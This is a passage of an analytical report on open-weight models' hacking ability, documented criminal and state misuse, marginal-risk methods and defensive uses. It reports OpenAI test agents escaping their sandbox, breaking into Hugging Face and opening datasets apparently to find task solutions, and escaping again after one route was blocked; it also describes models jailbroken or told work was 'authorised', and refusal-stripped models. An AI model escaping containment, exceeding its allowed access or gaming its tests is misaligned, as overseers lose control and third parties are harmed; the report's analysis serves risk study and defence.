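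Another difficulty is that models remember code. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. According to Help Net Security, code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can notice what has changed without understanding why the change is dangerous. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too, so the effect on the lag depends on whether open-weight or closed models benefit more. Nobody has published that comparison.

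noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version rebuilt from flaws found in the previous three months, which gives a rough idea of how large such effects might be. Some of the drop may come from the model remembering older flaws, and some from the newer flaws being harder. The perfect score also makes the lag harder to measure, because an open-weight model that later reached 100% on the old version would look level with GPT-6 Astra even if it were much weaker on new flaws.

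The US government has a similar worry about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another. A White House memorandum of April 2026 argued that models copied this way without permission only appear to perform comparably "on select benchmarks". *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) replied a day later that this was no longer consistently true, citing GLM-5.1's hacking ability as an example. Later evidence is mixed. GLM-5.3's scores on finding flaws probably overstate its ability, but the browser exploits it built with Anthropic's researchers used previously unknown flaws.

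Finally, the lag depends on which closed models are used for comparison. CAISI's comparison for GLM-5.3 included models that only vetted users can reach, and CAISI and AISI switched off the safeguards on the American models when they tested Kimi K3. Those comparisons suit working out when today's best capability will become public, but not a company that wants to know what an ordinary criminal can use this month. He cannot get Mythos Preview, and the public versions of the strongest models have safeguards against hacking requests. GLM-5.3 may not be behind the closed models he can use at all, unless he is good at getting round those safeguards.

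### The Zero Energy test

Open-weight models next have to match the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that both had taken over Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* says AISI had spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

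Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberate route for the attacker to discover. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate sections for office systems, administrators and research. The American security company SpecterOps helped AISI build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. The models started with network access but no login details, and had to gain control of the Windows systems in the research section.

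GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours reported in headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. AISI also reports that the models devised and tested new attack techniques when the ones they knew did not work, behavior it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

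Several features of the test made it easier than attacking a real company. AISI tested the models with their safeguards off. The network's computers had automatic protection, but there was no human or AI team to notice the intrusion and respond. AISI had turned off a group of Windows security features, including one that guards stored login secrets, because they did not work well in the simulation. The computers also lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first, so they effectively started with a foothold inside the network.

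The result is also a low estimate because AISI did not try larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guiding the model. AISI calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The network was small and entirely on the company's own premises, with no cloud services, real users or ageing systems, which AISI says is unusual today. A real company's network would be larger and messier, which might slow a model down or give it more openings.

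Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly finds. That seems fair, because the test shows what these models can do to an unmonitored network, and many companies don't monitor theirs at night.

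### When an open-weight model might match GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If the lag is four to seven months, an open-weight model would match it between 3 January and 3 April 2027. A company whose financial year follows the calendar would have settled its 2027 budget in autumn 2026, before anyone had seen the Zero Energy result, and the match would come within the first hundred days of that budget.

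Other estimates of the lag change the date but keep it within the same budget year. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months gives 3 March to 3 April. The eight months that Irregular's results suggest would give early May, and the longest lag AISI measured in 2025, ten months, would give early July. Haigh used a lag of four to six months, which he attributed to AISI, and said that open models comparable to Astra would likely arrive "during 2027". He also advised organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier.

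The weak point of this arithmetic is the assumption that the next lag will resemble the last one. AISI warned in July that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Part of the reason is that evaluators measure a lag by taking a new open-weight model and finding the older closed model it equals, so they can measure lags only for levels that open-weight models have already reached. In July no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview, so AISI's figure of four to seven months could not reflect how long that would take.

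GLM-5.3 was the first test of whether open-weight models could match the April jump, and the result is unclear. They matched it in four months on Anthropic's exploit-building figures, but had not matched it by August on Epoch AI's index. GPT-6 Astra was another large jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's average success rate in multi-stage scenarios was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it almost always succeeded on Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol never had. If large jumps take longer to copy than small improvements, April 2027 could be too early.

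Open-weight models are also fewer months behind closed models than they were, but by a rough calculation they are no closer in ability. AISI measures hacking ability by the length of task, in expert working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised that to every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the earlier rate, a model six to ten months behind would manage tasks about 40% to 60% as long as the frontier's. At the later rate, a model four to seven months behind would manage tasks about 35% to 55% as long.

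AISI calls such measures inexact predictors of performance, since models fail at some things that people do quickly and succeed at others that people find hard. Still, the arithmetic suggests that if the frontier keeps moving at this speed, defenders should expect each new open-weight model to add more to what attackers can do than the one before, even if the lag never shortens.

Open-weight models improve in steps, when a developer publishes new weights, as happened with GLM-5.2 in June, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August. When an open-weight model comparable to GPT-6 Astra becomes available therefore depends on the release plans of a few companies, most of them Chinese. Moonshot scheduled the release of Kimi K3's weights for 11 days after the model's launch, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's for two weeks. If the next release follows the same pattern, defenders will have about that long between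 learning how capable the model is and anyone being able to download it.

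## What harm has been traced to released weights?

Investigators have tied open-weight models mainly to sexual images of real people made without their consent and to break-ins at companies and public bodies. The evidence on images is older and clearer. In most of the hacking cases, the attackers used a model whose weights anyone can download, but may have reached it through an online service instead of running their own copy. If so, the company running the service could have noticed and banned them, and the harm had more to do with the model's weak refusals than with the release of its weights.

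### How to estimate marginal risk

Some crimes that people commit with an open-weight model would have happened without it. The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools, closed models and public information. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed estimating it separately for each kind of misuse, in six steps that they based on threat modelling in computer security:

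1. Name the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the harm or get past those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to whatever is new.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied the steps to sexual images made by altering pictures of a real person. The people who make these images are mostly individuals and online groups, and they target acquaintances as well as public figures. These people had tools such as Photoshop before open-weight models existed, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used simpler machine learning to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. The main defence was removal by social media companies, which a non-profit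 called Stop NCII coordinates across platforms.

Open-weight image models made the abuse easier and more precise. Someone can fine-tune a model to produce images of one particular person, and people with no technical skill can use that version once it circulates. A closed developer can block such requests, but users can easily get round an open-weight model's safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues cite several incidents in which this caused clear harm. They also think the abuse is hard to defend against, because many of these models run on an ordinary laptop or phone, so nobody can realistically stop them spreading. Authorities and platforms can still act against versions built for abuse and against the images themselves. Kapoor and colleagues assume that people will go on misusing the models already released, however safe later ones are, and conclude that the marginal risk is considerable. They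 add that AI-generated sexual abuse images of children may overwhelm the police.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to automated searches for software flaws and judged the marginal risk low as of February 2024. Attackers already had automated tools for this, and defenders could use the same models to find flaws first. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with an open-weight model. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Evidence that attackers use open-weight models has since appeared, most of it in 2026.

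### Hacking with open-weight models

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported malware called LameHug, which attackers had emailed to Ukrainian officials. The program sent requests to an open-weight coding model from Alibaba's Qwen family and ran the commands the model returned. CERT-UA linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. LameHug reached the model through Hugging Face's online service, so Hugging Face could block its access.

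A month later the security firm ESET announced PromptLock, which it took to be the first AI-driven ransomware. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to restore them. PromptLock turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University and had no victims. It used a privately run copy of gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, so no outside company could have seen its requests.

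Criminals also sell chatbots advertised as helping with fraud and malware. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues could not tell whether the tools advertised on the dark web relied on open-weight models. In June 2025, the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots sold under the name WormGPT. It found that one ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, but the other ran on Grok, xAI's closed model, so the sellers evidently did not depend on published weights.

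The first 2026 case came to light because an attacker's AI agent mistakenly exposed its own files to the internet, where Unit 42, the research arm of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, read them. The attacker sent an instruction over Telegram, and a DeepSeek model then looked for vulnerable servers, fetched published exploits and tried them without further help. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hacker Commands DeepSeek via Telegram to Launch Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes a session from May in which the model checked 84 servers running one product, found one vulnerable version and failed to break in. It then tried a product with about 25,000 installations in China, sampled around 100 of them, and failed there too.

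The attacker also worked by hand and tried to exploit more than 460 targets in all. Unit 42 confirmed three successes, and according to Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026), all three came from the manual attacks. The true number may be higher, because The Hacker News points out that Unit 42 also reported commands running on 11 other systems and did not reconcile the two counts. Andy Piazza, who directs threat research at Unit 42, said in IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* that most of the AI attacks his team saw were "not very successful".

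Attackers were much more successful in a campaign in August and September than in the cases known by July. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) analyses their use of Cairn, a free penetration-testing framework that gives a model a target and lets it choose one action after another until it succeeds or stops. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports 25 operations against at least 19 organisations, with unauthorised access or stolen data at 10 of them. Thirteen operations ran on GLM-5.2 and twelve on two versions of DeepSeek V4. The attackers often typed little more than a web address and a one-line goal.

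The victims included an American teachers' union and a standards body. The framework's log recorded access to more than a million of the union's member records, and the attackers overwrote a document in a live ballot at the standards body. Unit 42 believes with moderate confidence that the attackers aimed to collect intelligence for China. They told GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek that the work was authorised, and neither model refused. The same claim had often worked on GLM-5.3 in Anthropic's trials.

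It isn't clear why this campaign succeeded where the earlier one failed. The models, the software around them or the choice of targets may have been better. People also helped, since one task against a semiconductor supplier included network addresses and shared passwords that somebody had already gathered. Unit 42 found that AI increased the number of targets but not the sophistication of the attacks, which mostly exploited weak passwords, old flaws and badly configured services. The marginal risk in this case was the scale, as one operator or a small team tried to break into 19 organisations within two weeks.

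Other investigators have also found Cairn, but are less certain about the model behind it. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) describes an Amazon investigation of attacks on universities in East Asia. Agents failed to break in for nearly a full day, then found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging program. The security company Gambit traced a campaign against online shops that compromised at least 27 companies and stole more than 600,000 payment card records. These losses are larger than those in the Unit 42 cases, but Cairn is separate from the model it calls, so its presence does not show that the attackers used an open-weight model.

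State-linked groups use these models as well. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security research firm, said in August 2026 that hackers affiliated with the Chinese government had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work. According to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs from several groups. One group used DeepSeek to write exploits, another probably used it to attack a Taiwanese company's email, and a third used it to map a company's internet addresses. TeamT5 could not always identify the model. Attacks rose as these groups took up AI, but the groups may also have grown or received new orders, and some used closed models.

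| Case | Model | Investigator | Effect | Where the model ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LameHug, July 2025 | Qwen | CERT-UA | Malware sent to Ukrainian officials | Hugging Face's service |
| PromptLock, August 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | ESET | None: a university prototype | A private copy |
| Telegram-directed agent, May to July 2026 | Mainly DeepSeek | Unit 42 | AI-run attacks failed; three manual ones succeeded | Not established |
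| State-linked groups, reported August 2026 | DeepSeek, not always certain | TeamT5 | Exploits written, targets mapped, an email system attacked | Not established |
| Cairn operations, August to September 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 | Unit 42 | Access or data theft at 10 organisations | Not established |

The last column matters for marginal risk because an attacker may have used a model through its developer's online service instead of running a private copy. DeepSeek and Z.ai both sell such access, and the files that Unit 42 read in the Telegram case contained API keys, which programs use to log in to online services. If the attacker paid DeepSeek for access, he was using its model much as others use Claude, except that DeepSeek was less strict. Better refusals and monitoring at DeepSeek might then have hindered him, at least until he moved to a private copy. Academics played the attacker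 in the only case where the model certainly ran on a private copy.

### Attacks that used closed models

The best-known AI-run attack used a closed model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude Code in September to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack without substantial human intervention. Closed models also carried out the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026, but those agents belonged to OpenAI and no criminal directed them.

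NDTV reports two smaller cases. In one, a group called Slime22 broke into a Taiwanese technology company and used Claude Code to move around inside its systems, after posing as an engineer who was testing those systems. In the other, employees of a small Chinese company that sells hacking software asked ChatGPT to help them decrypt messages from a computer at a Western think tank.

These cases lower any estimate of marginal risk, because they show that attackers without open-weight models would still have had some AI help. Some marginal risk remains, since closed models take attackers more effort to use. Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, says Chinese hackers want Western models, but most choose DeepSeek because the Western models' stricter safeguards take a lot more work to bypass. The Telegram attacker likewise set up DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax, and apparently did little more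 than test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. By August TeamT5 had not recorded an incident involving Kimi K3, a stronger model than DeepSeek's, and thought it too expensive for hackers to run.

### Misuse that nobody sees

The published cases are a skewed sample because closed developers keep records of misuse and nobody does this for private copies. According to Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They’re Happening* (2026), Anthropic caught the 2025 campaign only because it ran on Anthropic's own platform, where staff watch for abuse. If the same hackers had used a private copy of GLM, the 30 targets might have noticed intrusions but would have had little reason to suspect an AI model and no way to tell which one.

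Investigators tend to discover cases involving open-weight models through attackers' mistakes. The Telegram agent exposed its own files. Amazon found a Cairn server without a password, Gambit worked from an attacker's staging server, and another company, NorForge, found more than 20 exposed Cairn control panels. Attackers who secure their servers would not appear in these investigations. They are probably also better at hacking, so the known cases may understate how well open-weight models work for skilled attackers.

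How much a lack of known cases proves depends on how likely investigators were to find them. If they had a one in ten chance of identifying each case, they would have about a 5% chance of missing all 28 cases if that many had occurred. With a one in two chance, they would almost certainly have found several of the 28. For private copies of open-weight models, the chance is probably closer to one in ten, though nobody has measured it.

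This reasoning applies to identifying the model, and much less to noticing the harm. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse is no evidence that open-weight models are safe, which is too strong for some harms. A large biological attack or a long power grid failure would be obvious whatever caused it, so the fact that none has followed a model release is some evidence of safety. It is only weak evidence about less visible harms such as theft, fraud and espionage, about attempts that failed, or about next year's models.

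Exposed servers allow a somewhat fairer comparison than company reports, because they show which models an attacker chose when no developer was monitoring. In both of the Unit 42 investigations described here, Chinese open-weight models did most or all of the work. But both involved Chinese-speaking attackers, and Anthropic blocks its services from Chinese-controlled companies. Criminals elsewhere might prefer different models.

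### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to estimate the possible misuse of gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the role of an attacker with technical skill and more than a million dollars for computing, who could retrain an existing model but not build one as good from scratch. They trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b, the larger model, to be as good as possible at biology and another to be as good as possible at hacking, and removed the refusals from both.

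They compared the copy of gpt-oss altered for biology with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model would give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On four biology tests run by OpenAI, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. It still fell well short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

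Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. On most of the tests, at least one existing open-weight model matched or nearly matched the unaltered gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that the company's internal safety advisory group reviewed the work and agreed that even the altered model had not reached High in biology or hacking.

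OpenAI was judging its own product, but it held gpt-oss to a strict test by giving only that model the extra biology training. The rival open-weight models would probably have scored higher with the same training, so the true difference between them and gpt-oss is likely smaller than the test results suggest. A weakness is that most of the questions were harmless substitutes for steps in making a weapon. A model can answer them well without making a novice any more able to do the laboratory work.

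The choice of baseline matters more than any of these details. Each release may look harmless compared with what is already public, while the total risk keeps growing. If five developers each publish a model four points better than the last, no single release adds much, but the public ends up with a model 20 points better than before. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and recommend weighing absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish. A developer that wants to publish has an incentive to choose the baseline that makes its model look ordinary.

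Closed models have advanced too. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product released a month before gpt-oss, as High in biology. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. If open-weight models trail in biology by the six months that CAISI measured for GLM-5.2 in general ability, they would have reached the level of Opus 4.6 around August 2026, although the lag in biology may well be different.

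The refusal tests on GLM-5.2 show how willing the model is to answer sensitive biology questions, but not how much its answers would help. Kapoor and colleagues cited two 2024 studies which found that language models gave would-be attackers no significant advantage over the internet in finding information. Those studies tested much weaker models, so they are weak evidence about GLM-5.2. They do suggest that information might not be the main obstacle to making a biological weapon, which may still be true.

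The altered gpt-oss was hardly better at hacking than the original, and neither the altered model nor o3 could complete any of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed one of AISI's simulated networks. The networks differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but a developer that had used gpt-oss to judge what open-weight models could do would soon have been wrong. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told the Canadian parliament that tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

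### Warnings about harm that has not happened

Some of the most alarming claims about open-weight models are forecasts or laboratory demonstrations. CBS News reports that Mindgard, an AI security company, jailbroke Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 in a week and got it to produce dangerous material about weapons and terrorism. The test shows how the model's refusals failed, but only Mindgard's researchers were using the model in it. CBS News also found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", developers' term for models whose refusals have been removed. That count doesn't show how many people misuse such models, and some users have legitimate reasons, such as studying toxic speech.

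In October 2026 Anthropic warned that small AI models could soon power a new kind of botnet, a network of hijacked devices under one attacker's control. The botnet would copy itself across small internet-connected machines such as smart ovens. Bergen and Mackenzie report the warning in *Open-source AI models carry more cybersecurity risks*, alongside an interview in which Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, said that open models carry more risk "by definition". Princen also leads sales to start-ups, and Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. This commercial interest is a reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't make the warning wrong.

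The documented attacks do not yet resemble this forecast. In the attacks where Unit 42 identified the model, the attackers used large models, and a person chose the targets or at least set the task. If a security company captured malware with a small model inside it, the role of published weights would be much clearer than in any case so far, because malware that runs its own model on a hijacked device does not need an online service that somebody could shut down.

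## What do defenders gain from open-weight models?

Security teams can download open-weight models as freely as criminals can. In July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after closed models blocked its requests. Z.ai says its GLM models have found thousands of software flaws. Organisations gain most when they have enough skilled staff to check a model's findings and fix the flaws.

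### The break-in at Hugging Face

That July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company ran the models as agents in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet, without the filters that normally block hacking requests. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

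On 8 July the agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. Over the next few days they used Hugging Face login credentials exposed online and flaws in the company's systems to run code on 41 of the production workers that process its datasets. They went from one worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the agents opened five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to the tests.

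Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the attack. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, staff first tried to use leading closed models to work through a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. This required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's.

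Hugging Face's staff switched to GLM-5.2 on the company's own infrastructure and used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. It still did not know who the attacker was. OpenAI did not know either until 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response.

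Safeguards on a closed model can lock out an honest user during an emergency. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises responders not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material, and Hugging Face recommends vetting and preparing a capable self-hosted model beforehand. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing open models, so it has a reason to tell the story this way. But OpenAI, which sells closed models, confirmed in July that Hugging Face had begun its forensic work with open-source models before the two companies made contact.

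The Hugging Face case is weaker evidence on other points. Nobody compared GLM-5.2's analysis with a closed model's, because the closed models were prevented from doing the work. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion before it turned to GLM-5.2, and few companies have as many engineers whose job is running large models. Developers of closed models could remove much of the problem by exempting responders from safeguards after checking their identity. Hugging Face said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

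### Privacy, cost and independence

Using its own machines also let Hugging Face keep the attacker's data, and the live credentials mentioned in it, inside the company. A firm that wants a model to search its private source code for flaws can benefit in the same way. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that a firm whose code had to stay in-house could not use GLM-5.3 during the two weeks when Z.ai offered it only as an online service.

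That protection comes from where the model runs, and it does not extend to the developer's other products. A company could download GLM to protect its code and still leak the code through the tool it uses to reach the model. Engineers discovered that ZCode, Z.ai's coding assistant, was copying entire source code repositories to overseas servers when it started up, according to The Standard's *Z.AI open-sources ZCode after coding tool uploads local data silently*. Z.ai has since published ZCode's source code, and says that it kept none of the data and never trained on it.

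The low cost of open-weight models makes it practical to scan code that nobody would otherwise pay to examine. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) puts the cost of running GLM-5.2 at roughly half that of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai charges $1.40 per million input tokens for GLM-5.3. At that price, reading 1,000 programs of a million tokens each would cost $1,400, plus $4.40 per million tokens for the model's reasoning and answers. The Axios article's main point is that attackers get the same low prices.

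Published weights also let outsiders examine a model without asking its developer, as CAISI and Anthropic did with GLM. By contrast, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research could study the agents that attacked Hugging Face only because OpenAI arranged it. Access to the weights lets independent people check a developer's claims about a model, though it doesn't make the model easy to understand.

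Finally, no supplier can withdraw a downloaded model. SuanNi reports in *From Claude Fable 5 Shutdown to GLM‑5.2 Full Release* that Anthropic's models were suspended in June 2026, within three days of Claude Fable 5's launch. A security team that relied on Fable 5 to sort alerts would have had to replace it at once.

### Z.ai's 2,436 vulnerabilities

When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it opened *披露账本* ("disclosure ledger"), a public register of flaws found with its models. The register listed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Z.ai rated 107 of them critical, 990 high, 1,286 medium and 53 low. It said the oldest dated from 1981 and that the average flaw had gone unnoticed for 26.6 years.

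Only 53 of the 2,436 flaws, or about 2%, were public. These include flaws in Linux, FreeBSD and Apple's Safari browser, and anyone can look them up by their identifiers in public vulnerability databases. Outsiders cannot check the other 2,383, or the severity ratings and average age that Z.ai calculated from the full list. Z.ai has a good reason to keep them secret, since publishing an unrepaired flaw tells attackers where to look. It may well be right about most of them, but so far the only evidence for the total is Z.ai's own claim.

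It is also unclear how much of the work the models did. noze found that Clouditera Security submitted 1,364 of the findings (56%), university laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai another 537, and the security company nsfocus 205. noze attributes the findings to a coordinated disclosure programme rather than to a model. Specialists presumably chose the targets and checked the output, so a small company that downloads GLM shouldn't expect similar results from the model alone.

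### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

A flaw found by a model helps defenders only after someone confirms it and writes a fix, and users install the fix. In an experiment from the research behind CyberGym, a test of flaw-finding, AI agents produced 759 crashes across 60 projects, according to noze. Thirty-five of these still worked on the latest version of the software, and human reviewers confirmed nine distinct, previously unknown vulnerabilities among them. That is about 84 crashes for each confirmed vulnerability. Current models probably waste less of a reviewer's time, because the experiment dates from 2025 and several crashes can come from one flaw.

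Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview suggest that better models have reduced false alarms, and that the backlog is now in confirming and repairing flaws. In a passage quoted by longform.social, Anthropic says that 1,587 of the findings its reviewers had assessed, or 90.6%, were real, and that 1,094 were of high or critical severity. It projected that the number of high- and critical-severity flaws would reach nearly 3,900 once reviewers had worked through the rest. This implies about 6,200 findings in total, of which people had assessed fewer than a third. By its own estimate, Anthropic had disclosed only 530 of the high- and critical-severity flaws.

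Those people are often a handful of maintainers of a program that thousands of companies use. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly to give them time to design patches. Alan Coopersmith (2026) of Oracle pointed to similar floods of reports, on the oss-sec security mailing list, among the maintainers of the Linux kernel and of the software that runs the internet's address system.

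The flood also undermines the embargo, the period in which a researcher and a maintainer keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. In the same discussion, Jacob Bachmeyer argued that if one person's language model finds a flaw, another person's will too, so maintainers should treat the flaw as already public. Clemens Lang (2026) of Red Hat supported him with evidence of duplicate reports. If they are right, the secrecy around Z.ai's 2,383 unpublished findings became less useful once anyone could download GLM-5.3 and repeat the search. Repeating it might still take the skill of a company like Clouditera, which would give the maintainers more time.

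The Hugging Face case gives one direct comparison of the speed of attack and repair. The agents first ran their own code on the company's systems on 11 July and had administrator-level access to several clusters within 13 hours. Hugging Face had closed the flaws they used to get in by 16 July, at most five days later. That is quick for a repair, but Hugging Face controlled every machine that needed it. A maintainer of open-source software has to publish a repair and then wait for each user to install it.

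Fixing one flaw may not delay an attacker for long either. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents had compromised Artifactory, and within two days it had blocked the routes they had used. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and on 8 July agents got out through a different, previously unknown flaw.

The most dangerous period may begin when a fix appears, because attackers can study it to learn what was wrong, as GLM-5.3 did with the Firefox fixes. A company that takes a month to install browser updates would be exposed for most of that month to anyone with the model. These cases are too few to give an average patching time for 2026, and companies differ widely, but even a well-staffed company takes days to patch, while attackers need only hours.

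### Whether the gain offsets the risk

Supporters of open release can argue that attackers will have AI whatever developers do, so restrictions mostly burden the people who obey them. David Sacks, a White House adviser, made this case after the Hugging Face break-in. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes his claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. This is one anecdote from a participant in the policy dispute, but it fits what happened to Hugging Face. Z.ai makes a similar argument on behalf of small security teams and open-source developers, who may never qualify for restricted models such as Mythos 5. According to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, Z.ai's "Open Source Shield" initiative will audit selected projects and provide model access for defensive work.

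Defenders may also have a lasting advantage. Fixing a decades-old flaw removes it for everyone who updates, and attackers then have to find another. Defenders know their own systems, too. In the CyberGym research, an older model's success rate rose from 3% to 17% when it received more information about the target. noze argues that a company's records of its services and software versions would help a model in the same way. This is plausible, but the benchmark used known flaws in open-source code, which attackers can also read.

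OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open-weight models with hacking skills close to the best would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with those models, and its own agents had just broken into Hugging Face. A stronger argument against release, which doesn't depend on his forecast, is that defenders can get most of the benefit without it. A developer can give defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or scan maintainers' code for them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai, too, gave selected security partners early access and offered maintainers scans of their public code.

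Open-weight models may also be better at attacking software than at repairing it. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking, but CAISI rated it significantly lower on a software-engineering test, which CAISI built itself so that models could not have seen the answers. Defenders need software-engineering skill to repair a flaw without breaking the program. If later models show the same gap, open-weight models will help people more with finding flaws than with fixing them.

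On this evidence, the gain probably outweighs the added risk for organisations such as Revolut and Hugging Face, which can run a model themselves, check the results and install repairs within days. The trade-off is probably worse for a hospital or town council with two IT staff and software that it updates every few months. Such an organisation gets little from the weights directly. Even if a free model such as GLM-5.2 can run slowly on one ordinary computer, as noze says, somebody has to read its reports. The organisation benefits when its suppliers find and repair flaws, but only after it installs the updates. Meanwhile, it faces attackers who have downloaded the same model.

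Defenders' gains therefore depend largely on how long they have a model to themselves. Maintainers would have needed to publish repairs for about 170 flaws a day to cover all 2,383 unpublished flaws on Z.ai's register in the two weeks before it released GLM-5.3's weights.

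## Can developers or governments limit the spread?

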